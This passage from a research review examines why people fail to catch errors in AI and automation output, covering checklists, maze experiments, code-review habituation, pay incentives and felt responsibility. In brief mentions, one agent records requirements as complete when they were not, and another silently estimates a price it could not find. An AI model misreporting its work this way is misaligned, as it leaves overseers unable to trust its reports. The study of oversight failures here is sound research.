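### Settling or failing to see

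Some experiments have asked people directly whether a machine's work is correct, which gives them a reason to look for faults. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Participants were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

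Participants accepted about half of the faulty assertions, even though finding faults was their whole task. One function was meant to report whether any two numbers in a list were closer together than a given threshold. Its assertion compared only numbers with different values, so it missed pairs of identical numbers, which are as close as numbers can be. Someone could read that line carefully and still miss the problem. Explanations in plain English did not improve judgments overall, and poor explanations raised confidence.

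People do better when they can work out the answer from what is in front of them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, gave 30 people a language model's plans for a robot that had to carry balls between rooms. Half of the plans were wrong, and a reader could find a mistake by following the robot from step to step. On average, participants judged 1.52 out of two plans correctly, or 76%. The comparable figure in He and colleagues' experiment was 50%, which is what someone would score by trusting every plan. But the experiments differed in several ways, since Chen and colleagues' participants had easier faults to find, a bonus for accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones and, in some sessions, immediate feedback about whether a plan was right.

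These comparisons involve different people and different tasks. A better test would be to ask people who had just accepted a faulty plan to find what was wrong with it. Those who found the fault could have seen it the first time but had stopped looking too soon. A higher standard would not have helped those who searched and still missed it. If 100 people accepted a faulty plan and 30 of them found the fault when asked, a remedy that only makes people look harder could prevent at most about 30 of those mistakes.

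People who are asked to look again can also infer that there is probably something to find. To weaken this clue, the experimenter should ask them to recheck sound plans too, and require them to name the fault, not just say that there is one. A second group should look for faults from the start. If this group finds more faults than the first group does on its second look, having accepted the plan makes its faults harder to see.

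That test would still not identify satisficing, since people who had been saving effort or reading too little would also find more faults when asked. To identify it, the experimenter has to find out whether people would have wanted something better. Participants could state their minimum standard before seeing the plan, rate the plan when they accept it, and then spend two minutes trying to think of an alternative. Someone who rates the accepted plan at 62 and then quickly thinks of one they rate at 75 has settled for less than they wanted.

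One small study has recorded people both settling for a fault they had seen and missing one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. One participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of six, and called that "probably good enough". Another task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. The other three weren't settling for an estimate, because they didn't know the agent had made one.

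### Acceptance criteria and checklists

The most direct remedy for satisficing is to raise the standard. Explicit acceptance criteria are written conditions that a plan or result must meet before the person approves it, and the simplest form is a checklist. In the example with plans worth 0 to 100, suppose that written criteria raise the standard from 60 to 80. The machine's plan worth 62 now fails, so the person keeps searching. On average, they think of five plans, rather than the 2.5 needed to meet a standard of 60, and end with one worth 90. But this works only if the person can see that the machine's plan falls short. If a plan worth 40 appears to meet every condition, a stricter list won't stop them from approving it.

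A checklist can also encourage satisficing, because it defines what counts as good enough. Once the reviewer has ticked every box, the list gives them no reason to ask whether another plan would be better. Checklists are therefore more useful for rejecting unacceptable plans than for finding excellent ones.

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment already had explicit criteria in a task brief that listed every requirement, and they could reopen it at any time. They still failed to fix 61% of the silent defects. The brief helped those who used it to design a test. One participant noticed that the supplied example never checked the requirement to ignore capitalization, tested it, and saw the code fail.

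Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They designed an interface that shows a checklist of the task's requirements alongside the agent's assumptions. In a trial, 12 people found errors faster with the interface, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, although a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate benefit. With the interface, they were also more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error, by 0.85 standard deviations, which may have made those errors harder to correct.

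Confidence might rise because a ticked box looks like evidence, even when it is based only on the agent's own report. In an earlier trial of a similar checklist, the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as complete, even if it was not. An automatic checklist would have the same weakness unless something other than the agent checked each item.

If a machine writes the criteria, reviewers can misjudge those too. Suppose that one in ten criteria is wrong, and that reviewers judge them as accurately as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment judged assertions. Out of 100 criteria, they would reject about five of the ten wrong ones and about 23 of the 90 sound ones. The plan would then have to meet the other five wrong criteria.

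People can instead write their criteria before they see a plan, which at least keeps the plan from lowering their standard. But they don't always know what they want in advance. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants changed their goals after seeing some results, for example by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu. A reviewer who revises the criteria after seeing the plan may have learned something, or may be adjusting them to fit the plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes organising oversight around the user's "mandate", meaning their expectations for how the agent should do the task, but does not test whether this helps people catch more faults.

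The list of assumptions may be more useful than the checklist beside it. In the earlier trial, six of the 12 participants praised the assumptions and two used them to find errors. In the aquarium task, the agent had assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two of the 12 participants had noticed. Stating this assumption on the screen points readers to a fact they may not have known to look for. It also shows them where the agent could have acted differently, which, like offering several plans, gives a satisficer a reason to consider an alternative.

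## Mazes, code review and paid accuracy: saving effort

Some reviewers miss a fault because they never look for it, and that may be reasonable, since checking takes time and attention and most plans turn out to be fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. But almost any careless approval can be explained afterwards as an attempt to save effort, so the explanation needs to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong.

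### When a check is worth its cost

The cost-benefit account compares the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. Checking is worthwhile when:

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the plan is wrong, d is the chance that checking catches the fault, L is the loss from a missed fault, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as L. Suppose one plan in twenty is wrong (q = 0.05), checking catches 60% of faults (d = 0.6) and L is 100. A check is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3. If a better machine is wrong one time in a hundred, a check is worth up to 0.6. Someone whose effort per check is 1 should therefore check every plan from the first machine and none from the second.

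So people who check a reliable machine less are not necessarily careless. If a check costs 1, checking stops being worthwhile when the machine's error rate, q, drops below 1/60, or about 1.7%. Suppose the rate falls from 1.8% to 1.6% and reviewers stop checking. For every thousand plans, they now approve 16 faulty ones instead of 7.2, but their total costs fall slightly, from 1,720 to 1,600, because they save 1,000 on checks. An organisation that counted only the approved faults would conclude that improving the machine had made things worse.

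A reviewer who guesses q and d correctly may still check too little, because the reviewer may bear only part of the loss. If 10 of the 100 falls on the reviewer and the rest on other people, the check is worth 0.3 to the reviewer but 3 in total. This is one reason employers make reviewers answer for what they approve.

### Mazes with a highlighted path

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the account by varying the effort required and the benefits in turn. In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. Participants first practised with feedback, so they could learn roughly how often it was wrong.

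In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half of them also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Showing the path made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, but in the large ones it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. This fits the formula, because solving a small maze takes about as little effort as tracing a given path through it, while in a large maze tracing is much easier than solving.

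In a second experiment, the path appeared as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. People accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. The written directions contained the same information, but people had to follow the words and the maze together to use them.

The third experiment made the AI's mistakes easier to see. For 16 people the highlighted path stopped at the wall it would have crossed, and for 15 others it turned blue after the wall. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that there may be no minimum level of overreliance, although 15 people are too few to be sure. If 18% of people would accept at least one such mistake, a group of 15 would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them. A program that can colour the path blue has also detected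 that the path crosses a wall, so it could discard the suggestion without involving a person. Colouring is useful when a program can detect that a plan breaks a limit, such as its budget, but a person has to decide whether that matters.

A larger maze takes more effort to check, but it also lowers d. Some people probably searched a large maze, got lost and accepted the AI's answer because they had none of their own. Highlighting the path is ambiguous in the same way, since it makes checking both easier and more accurate. Varying pay is a better test of effort because it changes only L.

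In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for one cent per correct answer in half the session and 50 cents in the other half. The AI was wrong on four of the 16 mazes, so a perfect check would earn an average of 0.25 cents per maze at the low rate and 12.5 cents at the high one. Participants' basic pay was 20 cents a minute, so those gains equaled the pay for less than a second and about 37 seconds of checking. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the high rate, as the formula predicts, but highlighting the path seems to have helped more than the extra money. If the published coefficients are log odds, as their size suggests, someone who accepted 60% of wrong suggestions at one cent would accept about 37% at 50 cents. Highlighting the path would lower the same 60% to about 11%.

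The fifth experiment measured the value of saved effort in money. The researchers had 76 people choose between mazes with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and mazes that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. They changed the offer until people had no preference. In the medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) for a highlighted path than for written directions. Because the researchers measured this preference separately from the mistakes, the experiment partly answers the worry that saved effort can explain anything. It does not show that the people who accepted wrong suggestions had weighed costs against benefits, since they may just have liked the easier task.

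A plan for a flight or a piece of software is usually more like the written directions than the highlighted path, because the reader has to compare each step with facts found elsewhere. Following the steps may not reveal the plan's faults, since a plan can be possible at every step and still be a bad idea.

### Explanations that replace the evidence

Many earlier experiments found that AI explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this was because the explanations saved people little work. For example, someone answering questions about a passage can read the passage about as quickly as they can read the AI's argument about it.

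In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Two documents that the AI had used were a click away on the same screen. In earlier studies, where the sources were links to other websites, people opened them only 10 to 28% of the time. Here, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The effort of reaching evidence seems to be a large part of what deters people from checking it.

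Participants still accepted 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 73% of its correct ones. The alternative was a button marked "do more research", which led only to a short question about why they had chosen it. They earned a flat fee, so a lack of effort could explain some of the 36%. The experiment also had no group without the documents, so we can't tell how many more wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them.

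The AI's written explanations reduced checking without improving decisions. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 57% of those who saw a justification of its verdict. All three groups accepted wrong verdicts about equally often. Some participants said they had spotted mistakes in the AI's logic by reading its explanations, and others used them as summaries. An explanation can make it easier to feel that one has checked a verdict without making the checking itself easier. A fair test of an explanation should therefore record what people stop reading when they get it.

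### Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

The maze experiments varied how much effort a check took and the reward for it. The formula also implies that people will check less as they come to believe that a machine is reliable. People who review code written by AI agents have had time to form such a belief. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin.

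Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into ten groups, from the earliest to the latest. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less approving.

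They considered whether reviewers had learned from experience that the agents' code was good, were giving way under a growing backlog, or were approving out of habit. They favour habit combined with a heavier workload. Comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most, and they argue that people whose trust was justified would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. The median review also came 13.5 hours after the request instead of 3.9, which they take as a sign of longer queues.

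Neither reason is strong. According to the cost-benefit formula, a reviewer who rightly concludes that an agent makes fewer mistakes should inspect its code less. And a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to comment on, so the fall in comments may mostly reflect the rise in approvals. If approved requests received no comments, the remaining reviews would have averaged almost the same number at the start (1.01 / 0.721 = 1.40) as at the end (0.79 / 0.576 = 1.37). This is only an approximation, because some approvals do come with comments.

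Yu and colleagues rule out some other explanations. The typical size of the agents' requests did not shrink, so the work had not obviously become easier. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. They also found that approvals rose with the number of requests a person had reviewed, not with the date. That would count against the idea that the agents had simply improved, but the two are hard to separate because a person's tenth review always comes later than their first. All four of the main agents received updates during the period, and reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give them.

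The missing measurement is code quality. Whether the reviewers' trust was justified depends on whether requests approved late in the period caused more bugs than those approved early. Even without that measurement, reviewers acting out of habit should respond to change differently from those whose trust is justified. Someone who has calculated that checking isn't worthwhile should start checking again when the stakes rise, for instance when a request alters the code that handles payments, or when an agent has just made a bad mistake. Someone acting out of habit should approve those requests as quickly as the others. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more silent defects just after a visible failure, which suggests that their attention could still recover, but they had worked with the agent for only a few tasks.

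Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing people their own approval rates alongside data on later defects. On the cost-benefit account, the defect data are the most useful of these because they help reviewers estimate q more accurately. A team could also raise q by planting faults. In the example above, a check is worth 0.6 when the error rate is 1%. Adding four faulty requests to every hundred would raise the rate to nearly 5% and the value of a check to about 2.9, provided that missing a planted fault was as bad for the reviewer as missing a real one.

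### Extra work for people who disagree

Saying that a machine is wrong often takes more work than agreeing with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants saw each figure with a table and judged whether the figure was correct. Half had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one.

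Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, as expected if they were saving effort. They missed more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who did not have to supply a correction, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Requiring corrections would do more harm where missing a fault is much worse than making an unnecessary correction, as is often the case for plans. A screen that lets the reviewer approve a plan with one click but asks for written reasons to reject it creates the same imbalance. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the machine's answers and another correct them.

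The experiment also offered half of the participants a bonus of 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no effect on accuracy, but an average participant could expect only 7.5 pence for ten tables, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of generous pay. The types of error people caught are more informative. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for counting emissions, which were at the bottom of every screen. More motivation might have led more people to read the rules, but it would not have helped anyone who read them and did not understand them.

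### What pay recovers

Other experiments with bonuses have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy raised the scores of people working without assistance from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance, and did not reduce overreliance among people with assistance. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a uniform bonus encouraged people to game the system and harmed their performance, while bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgment should add most reduced overreliance and improved decisions. The targeted bonuses also increased mental effort, so people completed fewer tasks, and some relied on the AI too little even when it was clearly better than they were.

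Marcoccia and colleagues' questions about films, which the AI nearly always got wrong, can help explain why pay recovers only part of what people lose. Participants in their first experiment with pay may have forgotten about the money. In a second, with 843 people, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. In a third, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically. The table shows the results with and without pay.

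| Experiment | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Pay narrowed the gap in correct answers between people with and without the AI from 18 points to 16 in the first experiment, from 17 to 11 in the second and from 20 to 13 in the third. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity for it. The narrowing supports that conclusion for some people, but most of the gap remained.

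Saving effort is a poor explanation for the rest. Participants could leave a question blank, which counted as "I don't know" and took less effort than asking the AI and typing in its answer. Without pay, they still asked for advice on more than five of the six questions. They may have felt obliged to write something, and copying the AI was the easiest way to do that. But once a wrong answer cost ten cents, leaving a question blank was easiest and also avoided the penalty.

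The payment rule also shows what participants must have believed, if they cared about the money. A right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost ten, so giving an answer with probability p of being right was worth:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

Answering is worth more than leaving a blank only if p is above one half. Paid participants with access to the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If we treat that as a probability, which is only roughly fair, an answer was worth 4.7 cents on average, so leaving a blank was the wrong choice. On this reading, they took the AI's answers because they badly misjudged how often it was right. More pay would not have corrected that, but telling them the AI's record on such questions might have. They could also have looked up the answers elsewhere, but the researchers didn't record whether anyone did.

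### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people accept an AI's answers with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined part of a task, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. They believe surrender goes beyond the ordinary tendency to save effort. In their first experiment, participants who consulted the assistant adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

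We can't tell from these figures how much thought went into each answer. The faulty assistant gave the wrong answer that each puzzle tempts people towards, with a short justification. People without an assistant were wrong 54% of the time, and many of them presumably gave that same answer. Some who agreed with the faulty assistant would have reached the wrong answer by thinking for themselves, so the assistant confirmed their mistake but didn't cause it.

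If people surrendered to the assistant to save effort, a time limit should have made them rely on it more. In the second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy but barely changed how much people relied on the assistant. They consulted it on 50% of puzzles with the limit and 54% without it, and adopted its wrong answers 72% and 75% of the time. This is weak evidence against the effort-saving explanation, because asking a chatbot also takes time, which may have offset any added temptation to rely on it.

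In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the assistant, the share of its wrong answers they rejected rose from 20% to 42%. They also adopted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best result for any incentive in these experiments, though Shaw and Nave can't say whether the money or the feedback was responsible. Feedback lets people learn how often the assistant is wrong, which is different from making them try harder.

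Pay and feedback also raised accuracy from 42% to 64% when people worked alone, and from 31% to 46% when they had a faulty assistant. The faulty assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points without pay and feedback and by about 19 points with them. These estimates are rough because each participant solved only one puzzle alone, but they give no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm.

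Checking these answers also took little effort. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Adding the prices rules out the tempting answer of ten cents, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The assistant was wrong about half of the time, so if such a check caught 80% of its mistakes, checking was worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 cents, without counting the lottery. That is generous pay for a few seconds of arithmetic, but people with pay and feedback still adopted 58% of the wrong answers they received.

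### What effort can't explain

The study that offered the most money did not involve a machine. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi four kinds of problem on which people often make systematic mistakes, including anchoring. The largest rewards were worth more than a month's income, 100 times the usual payment in such experiments. Very high stakes made the students take 40% longer, so they seem to have tried harder, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The largest gains came from relying less on intuition. According to Enke and colleagues, very high stakes did not come close to removing the bias in any of the tasks.

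People can therefore try hard and still not do much better. On some problems this may be because d is low. A person who doesn't know what to check gains nothing from checking for longer. Pay should help most when people know how to find the fault but haven't been doing so, as in a maze where they can trace the path. This may be why money reduced mistakes in the mazes but barely affected anchoring in Nairobi, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

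If people still make a mistake when they are paid well for accuracy and can easily check the answer, saving effort can't be the only cause. Few experiments have met both conditions. The Greek teachers who could have worked out a fair mark by counting ticks had an easy check, but the researchers didn't pay them for accuracy. The Nairobi students were paid well for accuracy, and one of their four tasks used easily checked puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. Many mistakes remained on that task even at the highest stakes, but no machine had suggested the wrong answers. Among experiments with a machine, Shaw and Nave's third comes closest to meeting both conditions, and mistakes were still common in it.

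False beliefs about the machine probably account for many of them. Someone who wrongly thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time will see little reason to check its answers, even for a good reward. This person is still saving effort, but they have misjudged the assistant's accuracy, and correcting that belief would help more than offering more money. In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more adopted more wrong answers. People who enjoy demanding mental work consulted the assistant less often, but once they had consulted it they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. These results fit the idea that willingness to think affects whether people ask for an answer and trust affects what they do with it, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

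Telling people the machine's error rate would help to separate the remaining causes. An experimenter could tell everyone that half of the machine's answers are wrong, pay them a dollar for each correct answer they submit, provide a check that takes five seconds, and record who uses it. Saving effort could hardly explain why anyone skipped the check under these conditions. If people ran the check, saw the answer fail and kept it anyway, something else would have to be influencing them, such as an anchor or a feeling that the answer was the machine's responsibility.

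## Hiring decisions and simulated flights: who feels responsible

People may feel that a decision is partly the machine's because of diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task each feel less responsible for it and unintentionally leave part of it to the others. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a 1989 experiment in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as people working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

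A reviewer who receives a finished plan may treat the machine like a colleague who has already gathered the facts, compared the options and discarded the bad ones. The reviewer then only reads the plan and approves it, so if the machine didn't compare any options, nobody has. Onlookers seem to divide blame between a person and a machine much as they would between two people. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants. In the last study, people who blamed one agent more blamed the other less, whether the other was human or not. But the participants were judging imaginary cases from driving, medicine and war, not their own decisions.

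The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Being accountable in this sense can make a recruiter check a machine's shortlist without making her feel that the choice was hers.

Sharing a decision can also reduce checking without changing anyone's feelings. A reviewer gains less by checking what someone else will also check, just as a reviewer who bears only part of a loss gains less by preventing it. Suppose a check takes 2 units of effort and is worth 3 units to someone who reviews a plan alone. If a colleague will also review the plan and catch 60% of faults, the first reviewer's check matters only for the other 40%. It is then worth 1.2 units, which is less than the effort it takes. If the colleague reasons the same way, neither of them checks the plan.

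An experimenter could separate this calculation from felt responsibility by varying the two independently. Some participants would lose a dollar for each fault they missed, and others ten cents. The experimenter would tell half of each group that the decision was theirs alone and the other half that they were making it jointly with an AI. If the wording changed how much people checked when the same money was at stake, a wish to save effort could not easily explain the difference.

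### Choosing job applicants

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tried to make people feel responsible and recorded how much they then checked. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as personnel managers. An AI dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. They did this once for the head of a marketing department and once for the manager of a psychosocial facility. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find the errors only by clicking through to the applicants' details.

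A control group of 28 people read a plain description of the dashboard. Another 33 also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. The remaining 32, the responsibility group, read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. They also read that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning, though nobody asked them any. Telling people to expect such questions is a form of accountability, so the text combined responsibility with accountability, which an experimenter would want to test separately.

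Kupfer and colleagues measured checking by time spent, clicks made and pages opened at each level of the dashboard, and decision quality by how many of the five suitable applicants a person chose. In the first task, the control group opened an average of 8.3 pages of detailed information, the responsibility group 10.5 and the group warned about errors 15.2. Only the warned group's increase was statistically significant. In the second task, the warned group opened an average of 2.3 transcripts of applicants' personality interviews, compared with 1.2 in the control group. The responsibility group again did not differ significantly from the control group.

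Neither text improved the choices. All three groups picked on average between 4.1 and 4.5 suitable applicants out of five in both tasks, which left little room for improvement. People who opened more of the detailed pages did choose better, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.34 in the two tasks, but this may be because careful people both open more pages and choose better.

The responsibility text did seem to change how people felt. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, the statement that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible "due to the GDPR". The responsibility group averaged 3.5 and the control group 2.6. However, the statement combined a feeling, a behaviour and a legal reason, and only the responsibility group had read about the GDPR, a European law. They may have agreed with the statement because they recognised the instructions.

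The lack of extra checking is also uncertain. The responsibility group opened 2.15 more of the detailed pages than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. That interval includes the warned group's gain of 6.9 pages, so the data don't rule out that the responsibility text worked as well as the warning. With about 30 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.7 standard deviations. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that taking part in an experiment makes everyone expect to be evaluated, in which case the control group may already have felt responsible.

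### Monitoring a simulated flight

Skitka reports an earlier experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol aligned with a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these participants that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

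People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The aid helped on the other 88 events, so their total score was higher, at 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, which was 94%, at about 82%.

After the flights, participants rated how far the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Among the 39 people in the analysis, those who agreed more had missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). With so few people, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.81. Belief that the aid improved accuracy correlated about as strongly with the two kinds of error (0.44 and 0.59). People who had stopped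 watching the gauges might have agreed with the statement about off-loading because it described what they had done, so the ratings may partly measure the errors themselves.

Skitka's next experiment compared 48 people flying alone with 48 pairs, and told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. Participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, or about 31%. If two people watched independently and each missed 31%, both would miss only about 10%, but the pairs showed no sign of such a gain. Each partner may have left the watching to the other, or both may have left it to the aid. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they may have been too busy to help.

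In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in a flight simulation. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people who knew beforehand that they would have to answer for their decisions checked the aid's recommendations more. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that the researcher in such experiments was present as an authority figure, which may have added to the pressure.

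Another accountability experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

Accountability did not help professional pilots in the same way. When Mosier and colleagues imposed it on pilots in a simulator, their performance did not change significantly, perhaps because airline pilots already answer for their flying every working day. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. This feeling did not depend on which group the researchers had put them in.

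### How much of the decision is the person's

A reviewer who feels that the machine made most of the decision may be right. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure the person's causal share by how unpredictable the person's choices remain once the machine's verdict is known:

causal share = uncertainty about the person's choice, given the machine's verdict / uncertainty about the person's choice

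Uncertainty here is Shannon's entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. Suppose a recruiter accepts half of all applicants, the machine recommends accepting half, and the recruiter agrees with 90% of its recommendations, both to accept and to reject. The uncertainty of her choice is one bit before the machine's recommendation and 0.47 bits after it, so her share of the responsibility is 47%. If she agrees 99% of the time, her share is 8%, and if she always agrees, it is zero.

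The measure does not reflect how carefully a person works. A recruiter who checks every application and finds the machine right each time has a share of zero, while one who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. A low share therefore shows that a person added little to what the machine had already determined, though they may still have checked its work.

This measure also differs from the ordinary idea of blame. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which introduced it, contrasts it with an older measure that gives an agent a responsibility of 1/(N + 1) for a known outcome, where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's own action would have been decisive. If a plan goes ahead only with a reviewer's approval, the reviewer's action is already decisive, so N is 0 and the reviewer is fully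 responsible for a bad plan. The same reviewer may have a causal share of 8%, because that figure measures how much the reviewer usually contributes across all plans.

To compare causal shares with what people report, Douer and Meyer had 60 students act as quality inspectors. The students judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, aided by a red or green signal from a classification system. The rectangles were harder to tell apart for half of the students than for the rest. Everyone worked with both an accurate and a less accurate system, and learned after each item whether they had been right. The "best share" in the table is the causal share a person would have if they combined their own information with the system's perfectly.

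| Person's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Best share | Actual share | Reported contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The reports rose and fell with the actual shares, so people had a fairly good idea of how much they were contributing. The students in the second row reported the smallest contribution of any group, yet they contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They would have scored better by following the signal and ignoring the rectangles. People who feel that a machine is doing most of the work do not always defer to it too much.

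These reports came from questions about how much people had relied on the system. Participants also answered a separate question about whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible" for the classification. For the accurate system, the low-accuracy students' average answer was 4.3, well above the 2.5 they gave their own contribution. The two averages are only roughly comparable, because the questions were worded differently and one was about another person. But they suggest that people think someone can be responsible for a decision they contributed little to.

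The ratings also depended more on how good the system seemed than on what people had contributed. A second experiment, with 30 students, compared two systems that could distinguish defective items equally well. One flagged anything remotely suspicious, so only about half of the items it flagged were defective. Students rated this system as much less capable. Their causal share was 85% with it and 43% with the other, and they also reported contributing more with it.

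### Whether the feeling comes before the poor check

People who think a machine is excellent may check it less and also feel less responsible, without either causing the other. The students' ratings fit this explanation. The flight experiment doesn't rule it out, because belief in the aid's accuracy predicted errors nearly as well as off-loading responsibility did.

Skitka's participants described their sense of responsibility only after the flights, Kupfer's after choosing the applicants, and the Greek teachers after marking. People who have checked very little may infer from this that the decision was not really theirs, and someone who suspects a mistake may prefer to see the machine as responsible for it. Mosier and colleagues also found that their pilots tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there, so pilots may also misremember how accountable they felt.

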